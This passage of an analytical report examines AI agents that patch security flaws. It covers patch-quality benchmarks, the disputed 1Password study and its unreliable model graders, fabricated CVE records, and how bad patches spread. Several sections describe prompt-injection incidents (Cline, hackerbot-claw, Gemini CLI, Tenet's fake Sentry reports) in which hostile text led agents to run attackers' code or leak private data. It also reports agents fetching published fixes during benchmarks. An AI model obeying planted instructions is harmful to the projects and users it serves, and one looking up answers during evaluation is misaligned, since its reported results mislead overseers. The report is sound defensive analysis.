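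Despite the ninefold difference, Llama introduced a detectable vulnerability in fewer than one issue in a hundred. Some of the difference may come from human review and testing, because the developers' versions had already been accepted into the projects, while Llama could not run the code. The scanners miss flaws that don't match a known pattern, so the true numbers could be higher for both Llama and the developers.

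The number of vulnerabilities introduced varied widely between agents. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, AutoCodeRover introduced 3, Honeycomb 2 and OpenHands 195. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap between them can't be due to the model.

OpenHands had more freedom to run commands and create files, and on a few issues it used that freedom excessively. After the researchers set aside test files and scripts for reproducing bugs, 148 vulnerabilities remained, all from 15 issues. Three issues accounted for 124 of them, and on one of those OpenHands produced a change of more than 500,000 lines. A simple limit on patch size would have stopped that change, but not a much smaller one to the web framework Django, in which OpenHands bypassed the framework's protections and allowed attackers to insert their own database commands.

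### Easy flaws and hard ones

Agents are most reliable when the crash report shows where the mistake is and the fix follows a familiar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that even the two baseline agents could handle many missing length checks, missing checks for null pointers, and format-string errors, where a program lets outsiders control a text template. Shadowsocks, a networking tool, had the same memory error in five places in one large function. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five together, including ones for which they had no PoC.

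Endless loops are much harder to patch, because the program never crashes and little else shows where the fault is. Neither the baseline agents nor the contest systems produced a valid patch for seven of the Java flaws, four of which were endless loops.

Flaws that involve a language model inside the program also seem to be hard for agents to fix. For example, if a program runs formulas that a model writes, an attacker who can influence the model can run code. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tested 20 combinations of agent and model on 41 such flaws. The agents' success rate was on average 10.8% lower than on other vulnerabilities.

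On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. This is because blocking everything the model writes removes the vulnerability but makes the software useless, while allowing most of it leaves the vulnerability in place. Sixteen of the 20 combinations fixed no flaws in at least one category, although some categories contain only a few flaws.

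### Tests written by people who knew the fix

Good tests catch many of these mistakes. When maintainers fix a flaw, they often add a test for the behaviour they want, and researchers can run that test on an agent's patch. A team at Northwestern University did this with 112 real bugs from 84 projects in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026). More than half of the bugs were in Go programs, and the rest were in Rust, C or C++.

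*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash on about 90% of the bugs but passed the maintainers' tests on only about 61%. So about a third of the patches that stopped the crash were wrong by the maintainers' standard. That is close to the share on PatchBench, which used different bugs and a different method.

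In one example, based on a bug in PHP, a patch made the program report an error whenever its inputs looked unusual. This stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to accept. The patch passed PHP's existing tests and failed only the maintainers' new test.

The Northwestern team also caught agents looking up the answers. One agent with web access fetched the real fix within its first four steps, and another copied a related fix from the project's history almost line for line. A human developer would sensibly look in the same places when fixing an old flaw in a live project. But a newly discovered flaw has no published fix to find, so these results overstate how well agents would do on new flaws. Shen and colleagues had turned off web search for this reason.

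*Vul4Py*, by Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports a much lower error rate. The researchers tested three agents and three simpler methods on 100 Python vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability had a security test, taken from the developers' fix, and the project's ordinary tests. Of the 119 patches that passed the security test, 15 failed the ordinary tests. They compared the remaining 104 with the developers' fixes and judged 98 equivalent, an error rate of 6%.

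However, the agents had a lot of help. Bui and colleagues told them which files and lines the developers had changed, so they could skip the step that went wrong in mruby. The agents could also keep working until they passed the project's checks, including a security test written by someone who already knew the right fix. Nobody has such a test for a new flaw. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and the best one correctly fixed only 41 of the 100 vulnerabilities. The tests caught most of its failures, which do far less harm than wrong patches that pass.

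### Tests that reject a correct fix

Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, giovannigatti (2026) built CVE-Bench from 20 recent vulnerabilities in Python projects. Many of the developers' fixes came without tests, so giovannigatti had Claude Sonnet write security tests and checked that each one failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code.

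In May 2026, giovannigatti found that five of the tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the developers' own. Correcting those tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points but did not change the ranking. The Northwestern team found a similar problem. An agent wrote a correct fix and its own test, but that test conflicted with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark recorded a failure.

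After the correction, the best model on CVE-Bench, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 30 of 60 runs. Not all of the 30 failures were wrong patches, because each run ended after 20 steps and GPT-5.5 often ran out of steps before it had changed anything. With only 20 vulnerabilities, the differences between models from the same company could be due to chance.

CVE-Bench is more useful for its individual cases. In one, JupyterHub, which lets many people share a computing server, made too many exceptions to its check against forged requests. GPT-5.4-mini found the right file, identified the exceptions as too broad and removed one of them. All the existing tests passed, but the model had removed the wrong exception, and attackers could still use the other. A reviewer would have seen a sensible change in the right place, with a correct explanation of the problem.

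## The disputed 1Password study and what its data show

The best-known failure rate for AI-written security patches is also the most disputed. In August 2026, three 1Password researchers reported that two leading models had cleanly fixed a flaw in only 26% of attempts. Almost six weeks later, Trail of Bits reanalysed the data and found that 86% of a selected half of the patches blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from different definitions of success.

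### Six recent and complex flaws

Mierczuk and colleagues chose six flaws that became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026 because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. One, called Copy Fail, gave ordinary Linux users full control of a machine, and another let attackers escape Chrome's sandbox. The other four let attackers run code through Exim (a mail server), ActiveMQ (which passes messages between programs), Spring AI (a Java library) and Gemini CLI (Google's coding tool).

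The vulnerabilities in the study had an average severity score of 9.1 out of 10, and the developers' own fix for each had to change several files, functions or code paths. Keith Hoodlet, one of the three researchers, told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they chose such serious flaws because defenders want to fix them quickly and might use a language model to do so.

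The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at their default settings, each in its maker's coding agent. The agents worked in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. Each flaw had nine prompts, which differed in how complete and accurate their information was. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of flaw, mode and prompt, producing 6,480 patches (2 models × 6 flaws × 3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 attempts). The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the agent seemed to have looked for the developers' fix, leaving 6,080.

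Of these, 26.0% fixed the flaw without wrongly changing anything else, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Another 20.1% fixed it but changed behaviour they should have left alone, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Most of these failures left the old flaw open without adding a new one, since graders found new vulnerabilities in only 4.5% of the patches, a figure that flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) quotes from the paper.

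More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code instead of removing that code. In Spring AI, text from users could reach a component that runs it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, but the right fix was to switch to a restricted component. Such a patch stops the known attack but might not stop a different one. On *Off-by-1 Labs*, the home page of its research unit, 1Password reports that only 17% of all patches were robust fixes.

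An attempt cost $2.11 on average with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including automated validation. At a 26% success rate, each clean fix costs roughly $8 to $11, but someone still has to identify it among roughly four patches.

### Wrong causes and wrong fixes

When prompts gave the agent a wrong cause or pointed it towards the wrong repair, 15% of the patches were clean, compared with 31% when the researchers had checked that all the guidance was right. Advisories often name a cause and recommend a fix, so a mistake in one could halve an agent's chance of producing a clean patch. For example, if an advisory for Lantern wrongly gave the thumbnail code as the cause and recommended a length check there, an agent that followed it would leave the full-picture view vulnerable.

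If one advisory in ten were wrong, these rates imply that a team's overall share of clean fixes would fall only slightly, from 31% to about 29%. The harm would be concentrated in the flaws with wrong advisories, and the team would have no obvious sign of which flaws those were.

A misleading test can cause similar problems. Salesforce, the business software company, reports that models debugging code did worse with a test that failed to expose the fault than with no test, because they relied on the test and made the wrong repair.

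Even with correct guidance, more than two-thirds of the patches weren't clean. To fix these six flaws, the agent evidently needed not only to know the cause but also to apply the repair everywhere it was needed without breaking anything.

Mierczuk and colleagues think from experience that human developers would have a good chance of noticing wrong guidance. Davi Ottenheimer, who wrote the flyingpenguin post, reasonably objects that they didn't measure this. Ottenheimer also cites a much steeper drop in the models' "fix rate", from 65.0% to 15.2%. The 65.0% clearly isn't the clean-fix rate 1Password reports for correct guidance, so the two comparisons shouldn't be mixed.

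### Models grading their own patches

Grading 6,080 patches by hand would have taken one person years, so the researchers had the models do it. Each model graded its own patches in a fresh session and also graded the other model's patches. The published figures average the two models' grades.

These grades are not very reliable. In *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, published on 15 September, Trail of Bits cites the 1Password paper's own checks. When models graded their own patches using five possible outcomes, they agreed with human reviewers in only 65.9% of the cases that people reviewed. The two models disagreed on 36.8% of patches.

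Some of the errors made the models look better than they were. The Linux developers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (a limit that is wrong by one), which they corrected in their next change. The graders had the uncorrected version as their model answer, and they flagged the error in only 24 of the 248 patches that repeated it. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches with a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. For Chrome, roughly 40% of the patches that used the right overall design only moved the flaw to another part of the code, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

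Other errors counted against the models. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on ActiveMQ penalised an intended change in behaviour. The 26% figure is therefore unreliable, but a more accurate count might not be higher.

Ottenheimer mainly objects to how the study presented its results. The researchers had found the Linux and Chrome errors themselves and described them around page 20 of the paper, yet they made 26.0% their headline figure. Ottenheimer calls this disinformation. The researchers published the errors, along with all the patches and the grading software, so it seems unlikely that they meant to deceive. But the original blog post mentioned neither the errors nor the low agreement with human reviewers, so someone who read only the post would not have known how weak the number was.

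Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, objects mainly to the 1Password study's scholarship. The study claims that there is very little earlier work on the subject and cites only 19 sources, mostly company blog posts. It omits AutoPatchBench, an obvious predecessor from Meta. It also contains arithmetic errors and an incorrect diagram, and calls comments from three people in the industry "peer review". Hussain wants a correction or a retraction. These faults are good reasons to check the study's figures carefully, but they don't show which way the results are wrong.

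### How the same patches give 26% and 86%

Trail of Bits objects that two of the nine prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix, and that one of the three modes did not let them build or run code. Its reanalysis dropped those prompts and that mode, which left 3,360 attempts. It also excluded attempts in which the agent had consulted the developers' fix, leaving 3,067. Of those, 2,634 blocked the supplied exploit.

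| | 26% clean | 86% blocked the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Patches counted | 6,080 | 3,067 of the same patches |
| Meaning of success | Closes all known exploit paths and makes no wrong change to behaviour | Stops the one exploit supplied with the task |
| Basis for the verdict | Grades from two language models | Recorded test results |
| Prompts | All nine | The seven that didn't direct the agent to a wrong fix |
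| Could the agent run code? | In about two-thirds of the trials | Always |

The misleading prompts account for little of the gap. If the 15% applies to the two prompts Trail of Bits dropped, the other seven averaged about 29%, only three points above the headline figure.

The ban on testing probably matters more, but its effect is also limited. The graders rated about 1,580 of the 6,080 patches as clean. Even if all of those were among the 3,067 patches that Trail of Bits kept, only 52% of the kept patches would be clean. At least 1,050 of the 2,634 patches that blocked the exploit, or 40%, were therefore not clean by the graders' standard. The true share of unclean patches is probably higher, because some of the clean ones came from trials that Trail of Bits excluded.

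Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit doesn't prove the repair is complete. Lantern's thumbnail patch would count towards the 86%. PatchBench, which tested different flaws and didn't use a language model as judge, also found that far more patches stopped the original crash than fixed the flaw.

The firm makes a fair point about the instructions. Agents that received an exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, and the graders then marked them down for not fixing paths that the exploit never used. The study is therefore a poor guide to the models' best performance, but a better one to how agents perform when they stop at the first patch that passes, as many remediation agents do.

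The share of clean fixes also depended heavily on the flaw, ranging from 3% for one to 60% for another. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the six-flaw average at about nine percentage points, so six other complex flaws could easily have averaged 17% or 35%. Team Atlanta chose its contest flaws for variety rather than difficulty, and agents correctly fixed 57% to 71% of them.

Wheeler notes that the study clearly stated that it covered only complex vulnerabilities, but many news summaries left that out. CyberScoop's headline, *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, is one example, although the article itself mentions the complexity and warns that newer models might do better.

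### Mistakes in human fixes

The study has no human figure to compare with either percentage. To provide one, Trail of Bits checked its records of 236 security assessments from 2024 to 2026. Its clients had submitted first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities, and 283 of these fixes, or 12.5%, did not fully resolve the problem. The developers maintained the software themselves, had detailed reports and knew that someone would check their work. But the audits covered whatever flaws were found, while the study used six hard cases, so the 12.5% can't be compared directly with the study's figures. Trail of Bits agrees that a proper comparison would need the same tasks and working conditions.

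One flaw allows a direct comparison between an agent's patch and a maintainer's, though a single case proves little. In its paper, 1Password criticises a patch for the web server freenginx that an agent wrote under the direction of a Trail of Bits engineer. The patch left one vulnerable path open and added a new crash, and Trail of Bits accepts the criticism. The freenginx maintainer rejected that patch and wrote another, which closed all three vulnerable paths but introduced the same crash. Both the agent and the maintainer had missed what would happen if a request ended early.

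Trail of Bits also cites its record in Patch the Planet. By mid-September, maintainers had decided on 186 pull requests and merged 126 of them. In 33 of those 126, the security fix itself needed revision before the merge. Engineers had already checked these patches, so the agents' unchecked work was presumably worse.

### 1Password's reply and the interests involved

1Password revised its blog post on 26 October. The post now describes the study as a "first phase" that modelled plausible limits on developers, including default settings, cost limits and wrong information. It acknowledges that these constraints may have held the agents back, and says the effect of stronger verification is a useful next question. It keeps the 26% figure, gives no date for a second phase and does not respond to the criticism of the grading. The new title includes "complex, novel", after Ottenheimer complained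 that the old one left out "complex". Hoodlet was not an author of the revision.

The post also includes advice from Anthropic, which makes one of the two models. Anthropic thinks verification has fallen behind patch writing. It recommends running code to check a patch instead of just inspecting it, and having experts do the final review for now.

1Password and Trail of Bits both had something to gain. The study was the first project of Off-by-1 Labs, 1Password's new research unit, and the unit's page shows the failure rates alongside links to product demonstrations. 1Password sells password and access management, so it benefits mainly from the attention. Trail of Bits has a more direct stake, because the paper criticised one of its patches and because it runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, whose model the study tested.

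The two companies in the dispute have close ties. According to Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, all three of the study's authors came to 1Password from there. 1Password's *Strengthening Snow for the open source community* describes a security review by Trail of Bits that 1Password paid for. 1Password released all 6,480 patches, so outsiders don't have to rely on either company's account.

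### Findings that don't depend on the 26%

Wrong guidance probably did have an effect, despite the poor grading. Random grading errors tend to make two groups look more alike, so they would normally shrink a gap like the one between 31% and 15%. The errors could have created the gap only if the graders had been harsher on patches from the misleading prompts, and none of the critics has found that they were.

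The graders were also much better at judging whether a patch had fixed the original flaw, agreeing with human reviewers 87.7% of the time. They judged that about half the patches had not fixed it. That share includes patches from agents that were given bad advice or couldn't test their work, so it would be lower under good conditions.

Ottenheimer accepts another finding, based on reading the patches, that models fix the path shown in the proof of concept but miss a parallel path to the same flaw. giovannigatti saw this mistake repeatedly across models and tasks.

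The study's most reliable figure is its count of 248 patches that repeated the Linux error. The researchers found these patches by comparing each rewritten function with the corrected fix, without using a model's judgement, and anyone can repeat the comparison. Two models made the same mistake as the kernel's own developers. When the models then graded patches, they missed the error about nine times out of ten.

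## Whether outsiders can steer the agent through advisories and bug reports

The 1Password researchers misled agents only to measure the effect, but a stranger who writes to a real project may want the agent to do harm. Suppose the person who reported the Lantern crash is hostile. They could include an instruction in the report telling the agent to abandon the repair and do something else, such as reveal a password. They could make a false technical claim, for example that only the thumbnail code copies captions. Or they could recommend a harmful remedy, such as replacing Lantern with a package they control.

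Planted instructions, false claims and harmful recommendations need different defences. Instructions to an AI system don't belong in a bug report, so a filter can look for them. A false claim, such as one about thumbnails, looks just like a true one, and the agent can detect it only by studying the code. Most advisories recommend a version or a package, so a harmful recommendation looks normal until somebody checks where the package comes from.

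### How a vulnerability record gets its contents

Nearly 500 organisations, known as CNAs, can assign CVE numbers. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA should assign one when it has "reasonable evidence" that a flaw exists. If it can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning a number, so that people can discuss the issue by name. This is sensible for a catalogue, but an agent that tries to fix every entry will also act on the doubtful ones.

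Anyone who asks MITRE for a CVE number has to identify the affected product, categorise the flaw and express a good-faith belief that it is real. MITRE then looks for reasonable evidence "to the extent practical". MITRE and most other CNAs that cover other people's software work on the "honor system", as the Oracle engineer Coopersmith wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026). They often lack the money, the software or the details to reproduce a flaw.

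Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database used to provide a second check by analysing new records and scoring their severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The staff have fallen behind, even though they processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. In April 2026, NIST, which runs the database, announced that it would move backlogged records from before March to a "Not Scheduled" category (NIST, 2026). The Record reported that NIST also stopped giving every record its own severity score.

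GitHub's advisory database has a better safeguard against outside edits. GitHub's curators review each proposed change. They also tag the original publisher if the advisory came from a project on GitHub, though the publisher doesn't have to comment.

Even an organisation authorised to publish CVE records can put unrelated text in them. jericho.blog's *Wait… We Needed That CNA Rule?!* (2026) reports that VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns CVE numbers, had started adding one-line advertisements to its descriptions, which the CVE rules forbid. An advertisement won't hurt an agent, but a company whose agents treat CVE descriptions as trusted text is relying on a rule that VulDB has already broken.

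### How many records are false

Few published CVE records are rejected or disputed. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), a member of the CVE Program's board counted 40,480 records numbered for 2025. CNAs had rejected 85 of them after publication, and another 120 had a "disputed" tag, about 0.5% in total. The figures for 2023 and 2024 were similar. The author suggests that most records may be basically sound, but also that the dispute process may be so tiresome that few people bother. The count also leaves out records that describe a real flaw but give the wrong cause, since nobody would reject the whole record for that.

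False vulnerability records are older than today's language models. Tech Newsday's *Bogus security reports plague open-source projects* (2023) described invented vulnerabilities in curl and the PostgreSQL database, one with a severity score of 9.8. They seemed to come from tools that searched developers' notes for phrases such as "buffer overflow" and requested a CVE number without checking anything. The curl project has since become a CNA, so it is now the first to decide whether a reported flaw in its own code gets a CVE number. People can still send it bad reports, and AI-written ones were among the reasons it stopped paying for reports.

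The volume of such reports has grown. A speaker from the CVE community told the DEF CON security conference that the first four months of 2026 were full of "AI slop", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) record that participants complained of hallucinations, duplicates and false alarms, although some said AI also helped them write better reports faster.

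AI companies may soon write more of the CVE records. The CVE Program has drawn up pilot rules that let them assign CVE numbers to flaws they find. If the software's supplier is not a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), the AI company must contact it and can publish after 72 hours unless another CNA has already done so, and a volunteer who is away during that time could easily miss the chance to object.

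### Fifty-four invented flaws

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 advisories, most of them about SQLite, a database built into a huge number of phones and programs. MITRE assigned CVE numbers to many of them. The security firm JFrog concluded that 54 were fabricated and that the other described a real bug but included unverified details.

In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a JFrog analysis, Berger (2026) examined six of the SQLite entries. One placed the fault at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. Others named functions that did not exist in the affected version. Another listed SQLite 3.51.3 as the fix, although that release did not change the file concerned. Berger ran the supplied proof-of-concept inputs in a test build with a sanitizer, and none caused a crash. Three of the six entries nevertheless had critical severity scores, and Red Hat, a major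 Linux supplier, briefly gave one of them the maximum of 10.0.

In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, SQLite's creator warned users about a batch of CVE entries on 29 July (Hipp, 2026). MITRE rejected the entries two days later. Hipp complained in the warning that MITRE accepts entries without validating them but demands a lot of validation before removing one. He later said that MITRE had never contacted the SQLite developers, and he attributed the removal to pressure from others.

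Under the CVE rules, a CNA should make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier. But the version in force since 25 August lets a CNA of last resort, which is MITRE's role here, skip this step for suppliers that are not CNAs. SQLite is not a CNA, so MITRE would not have to contact it next time either. The amount of process involved in becoming a CNA put Hipp off. MITRE plans to ask requesters for better data and use more technology to sort claims, but its list of improvements does not include reproducing the flaws.

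Berger warns that an agent given such a record might hunt for a function that doesn't exist and then make needless changes. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* repeats the warning, but neither gives an example of an agent doing so. The risk depends on how the agent works. One that must reproduce a flaw before patching it would not have patched anything in response to the six entries Berger tested. A pipeline that starts work as soon as a vulnerability is announced, like the one in VirtusLab's guide, would have had at least two days to act on them. If it only changed version numbers, it might have moved a project to SQLite 3.51.3. That release is real, so the update would have been pointless but probably harmless.

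An agent that writes patches for flaws it can't trigger, as RoboDuck did in DARPA's contest, would have been more likely to change sound code. A model may also detect false entries. Hipp reports that the Linux company SUSE gave many of the entries to Claude, which flagged them as fabricated.

But these fakes were crude, and anyone who opened the source code could see that the functions and line numbers were wrong. A hostile report about Lantern would be much harder to catch if it described a real crash, included a file that triggered it, and was false only about the cause. Reproducing the crash would then make the report look more trustworthy. To find the false claim, the agent would have to trace the caption's length back to where Lantern first accepts it.

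### Agents that acted on strangers' text

The clearest case of users receiving unwanted software involves Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers had Claude read and respond to every new issue on their GitHub page, and gave it more permissions than the job needed. On 9 February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan warned publicly that anyone with a GitHub account could use this set-up to steal the credentials for publishing Cline. Eight days later, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

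People downloaded that version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). A researcher at Endor Labs rated the overall impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the release did not start its background service. Cline's developers revoked the stolen token, released a clean version and changed how they publish.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to the flaw that Khan had described, and The Hacker News agrees. Cline's statement, as The Hacker News quotes it, mentions only a compromised publishing token. The timing makes the link very plausible, but the public evidence that the attacker got the token by steering Claude is indirect.

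In the same month, an AI-powered bot called hackerbot-claw attacked projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog, Aqua Security and others. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the bot ran its own code on several targets and stole credentials that allowed changes to code. According to daily.dev, it succeeded against five of seven targets and deleted 178 releases of Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. Most of its methods exploited ordinary automation scripts, but it also tried prompt injection against Claude Code, which detected the attempt immediately. Datadog found malicious issues and pull requests in two of its public projects and says its existing controls worked.

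Attackers were still using ordinary scripts in September, with no need for an AI agent. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, describes a campaign of at least 83 malicious posts to 61 public projects, most of them made within 43 minutes. The security firm Radware found evidence that the planted commands ran in two cases, but couldn't tell whether they had changed any code. The campaign shows that attackers already post hostile text to public projects in bulk, in the same places where remediation agents look for work.

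On 24 April 2026, Google published an advisory for a flaw in Gemini CLI, its coding tool. The flaw was rated 10.0 out of 10 for severity, though nobody is known to have exploited it. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), older versions automatically trusted the settings in a project folder when they ran without a person present. In one mode they also ignored the user's list of permitted commands. Projects that used the tool to sort strangers' issues or review their pull requests could therefore have run a stranger's commands.

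Researchers at Pillar Security had reported the problem on 16 April and demonstrated a full attack four days later, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*. Google's repair made the tool require explicit trust and apply the list. Google also told users to review their automated workflows by hand, because some would stop working after the update. A notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, mentions no active exploitation. The score of 10.0 measures how bad an attack could have been, not how much harm was done.

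In two other cases, researchers got agents to leak private data. In May 2025, Claude was reviewing issues in a public project when it followed instructions a researcher had planted there. It copied material from the developer's private projects into a public pull request, according to SecuritySenses. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma Labs caused a similar leak from GitHub's own agent feature in July 2026.

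### A false remedy that agents followed

Most of those agents were sorting or reviewing issues. A test by Tenet Security is closer to vulnerability repair, because the developers had asked their agents to fix errors. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the researchers submitted false error reports containing bogus repair advice to Sentry, a popular error-tracking tool. The agents treated the advice as if it came from Sentry itself and ran the researchers' code with the developer's full privileges.

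Tenet's researchers report an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and say they confirmed the weakness at more than 100 real targets. They also found 2,388 organisations with the same exposure. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming results, and its researchers had designed and refined the attack they measured. Still, the test is strong evidence that an agent may trust a remedy because of where it appears. A vulnerability database is a similar source, since people expect its recommendations to be genuine.

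The test combined a harmful remedy with prompt injection, because the supposed fix was a command for the agent to run. It doesn't show how agents would treat an advisory that only names a bad version. A careful agent could compare that version with the releases on the maintainers' own site before installing anything. To find that the claim about SQLite 3.51.3 was false, the agent would also have had to compare the code of the two releases.

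### How well models resist

Claude Code detected hackerbot-claw's attempt, which is encouraging, but that was one attempt by one bot. Tenet's researchers found that agents ran the planted code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. The researcher in Constantin's report had similar success with a different method, hijacking Claude Code up to 80% of the time. Both results come from people looking for attacks that work, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would fall for an average hostile report. More capable models have also come out since Tenet's test in June.

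Google's repair to Gemini CLI limits which commands the tool will run instead of relying on Gemini to recognise an attack, which suggests that Google has limited trust in its own model. Google also advises anyone who processes strangers' text with the tool to allow only a few safe commands.

A low failure rate would not be very reassuring either, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If an agent resists 99% of hostile posts, each attempt is independent, and the agent reads 83 of them, as many as in the September campaign, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸³, or about 57%. Real attempts are not independent. An agent that resists one post will probably resist a near-copy, but an attacker can also learn from failures and change the next attempt.

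Shahriar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after surveying 274 papers. They found that no single type of defence did well on robustness, coverage, cost and scale together, and that stronger protection consistently made agents slower and more expensive. Most of the attacks they reviewed required no inside knowledge of the model. Most defences were aimed at injection, so they would do little against a false report that contains no instructions.

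### From a false report to a merged patch

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which adversarial inputs, including hostile bug reports, led repair agents to write patches that passed functional tests but were insecure. These results come from experiments, and there appears to be no public case of a project merging a harmful patch that an agent wrote because of a poisoned advisory.

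This is partly because attackers have had easier options. At Cline and in the February campaign, they wanted credentials, which let them publish or delete releases directly. A bad patch takes longer and has to get past tests and usually a reviewer. Limiting what an agent can reach protects well against credential theft. As more projects adopt such limits, misleading the agent about a repair may become more attractive to attackers.

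The absence of a known case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful attack would be hard to tell from an ordinary mistake. Even the best agents on PatchBench often stopped the crash with a wrong patch, without any attacker involved. A bug report can also affect security without being hostile or false. Sajadi and colleagues found that most of the vulnerabilities in their AI-written fixes came from bug reports that lacked code examples, the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the problem. They used models from 2024, and the reports may have differed in other ways, but maintainers receive many incomplete reports from honest people.

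If Lantern's maintainers later found that the full-picture view was still vulnerable, they would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake. They couldn't tell from the patch whether the stranger had deliberately misled the agent or had just described what was on the screen.

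## How far one bad patch or one hijacked agent can spread

If Lantern's maintainers merge the thumbnail patch, their build pipeline will publish the mistake in a new version, say 2.4.1, and many programs that use Lantern will pick it up without anyone deciding to. A program usually lists a range of versions it accepts, not one exact number. By convention, a change in the last part of the number means a small repair that breaks nothing, so a program that accepts any 2.4 version can get 2.4.1 the next time someone builds it.

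Other projects keep a lockfile, which records the exact versions from the last build, and stay on the old version of Lantern until somebody updates the file. Bots such as Dependabot propose this update in a pull request. If the project merges these requests automatically, the lockfile delays the new version only until the tests finish. The project then publishes its own release, and its users pick up the faulty patch in the same way.

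### Counting the users of keyv

keyv is a small JavaScript library for storing values by name. It has 154 million downloads a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and 1,703 packages depend on it, according to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026). Hardly anyone chooses keyv deliberately. ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, uses file-entry-cache, which uses flat-cache, which uses keyv. As Aguirre points out in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, most projects with ESLint therefore have these libraries several levels down in their dependencies.

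The number of packages that depend on a library can be a poor guide to how widely it is used, because a few very popular dependants can matter more than thousands of obscure ones. According to Datadog Security Labs, 174,000 npm packages depend on axios, a library for sending web requests. That is about a hundred times as many as depend on keyv, yet axios has fewer weekly downloads than keyv, at a little over 100 million according to VentureBeat.

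Download counts can also overstate how far a bad release spreads, because they cover every version. When attackers published a malicious keyv 6.0.0 in August 2026, npm's default version stayed at 5.6.0, so a plain install didn't fetch the malicious release. Only projects that specified 6.0.0 or accepted a very wide range of versions were exposed. A security fix normally goes out as a small release that most dependent projects accept, so a faulty fix could reach a larger share of keyv's users than this attack did.

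### Update bots and their imitators

Dependabot opens pull requests for version updates, which keep a project's libraries current, and for security updates, which respond to an advisory. InfoQ (2026) reports that version updates used to help attackers, because build pipelines could pull in a malicious release within minutes, before a person or a scanner had looked at it. In response, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announces a default wait of three days for version updates, but not for security updates.

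Remediation agents now work alongside these bots. An agent assigned to an alert also tries to repair any tests that the update breaks, and GitHub lets users assign several agents to the same alert. A project's history can therefore fill up with automated changes, and attackers have disguised their own changes as automated ones.

In the first documented case, in July 2023, attackers with stolen access tokens added malicious code under Dependabot's name to hundreds of GitHub projects, most of them belonging to Indonesian users. The code stole the projects' secrets and the passwords that visitors typed into web forms. Checkmarx's *Surprise* suggests the attackers chose the name because many developers don't check what Dependabot changes. CNCF's *Fake Dependabot commits* says maintainers merged the commits, but also that the attackers used the tokens to push them directly. The disguise may therefore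 have served mainly to keep people from examining the commits afterwards.

Three cases from 2026 are similar:

- In April, a malicious version of the official JavaScript package for Intercom, a customer-messaging service, added an automation script disguised as Dependabot to projects it infected, according to the security firm Upwind.
- In June, a worm pushed the same commit to five of one maintainer's projects within 49 seconds. Florescu (2026), the maintainer, writes that it imitated GitHub's own automation account but had no signature.
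- In August, the worm that spread from keyv made commits under Claude's name. They carried GitHub's green "Verified" badge, although Claude had no part in them.

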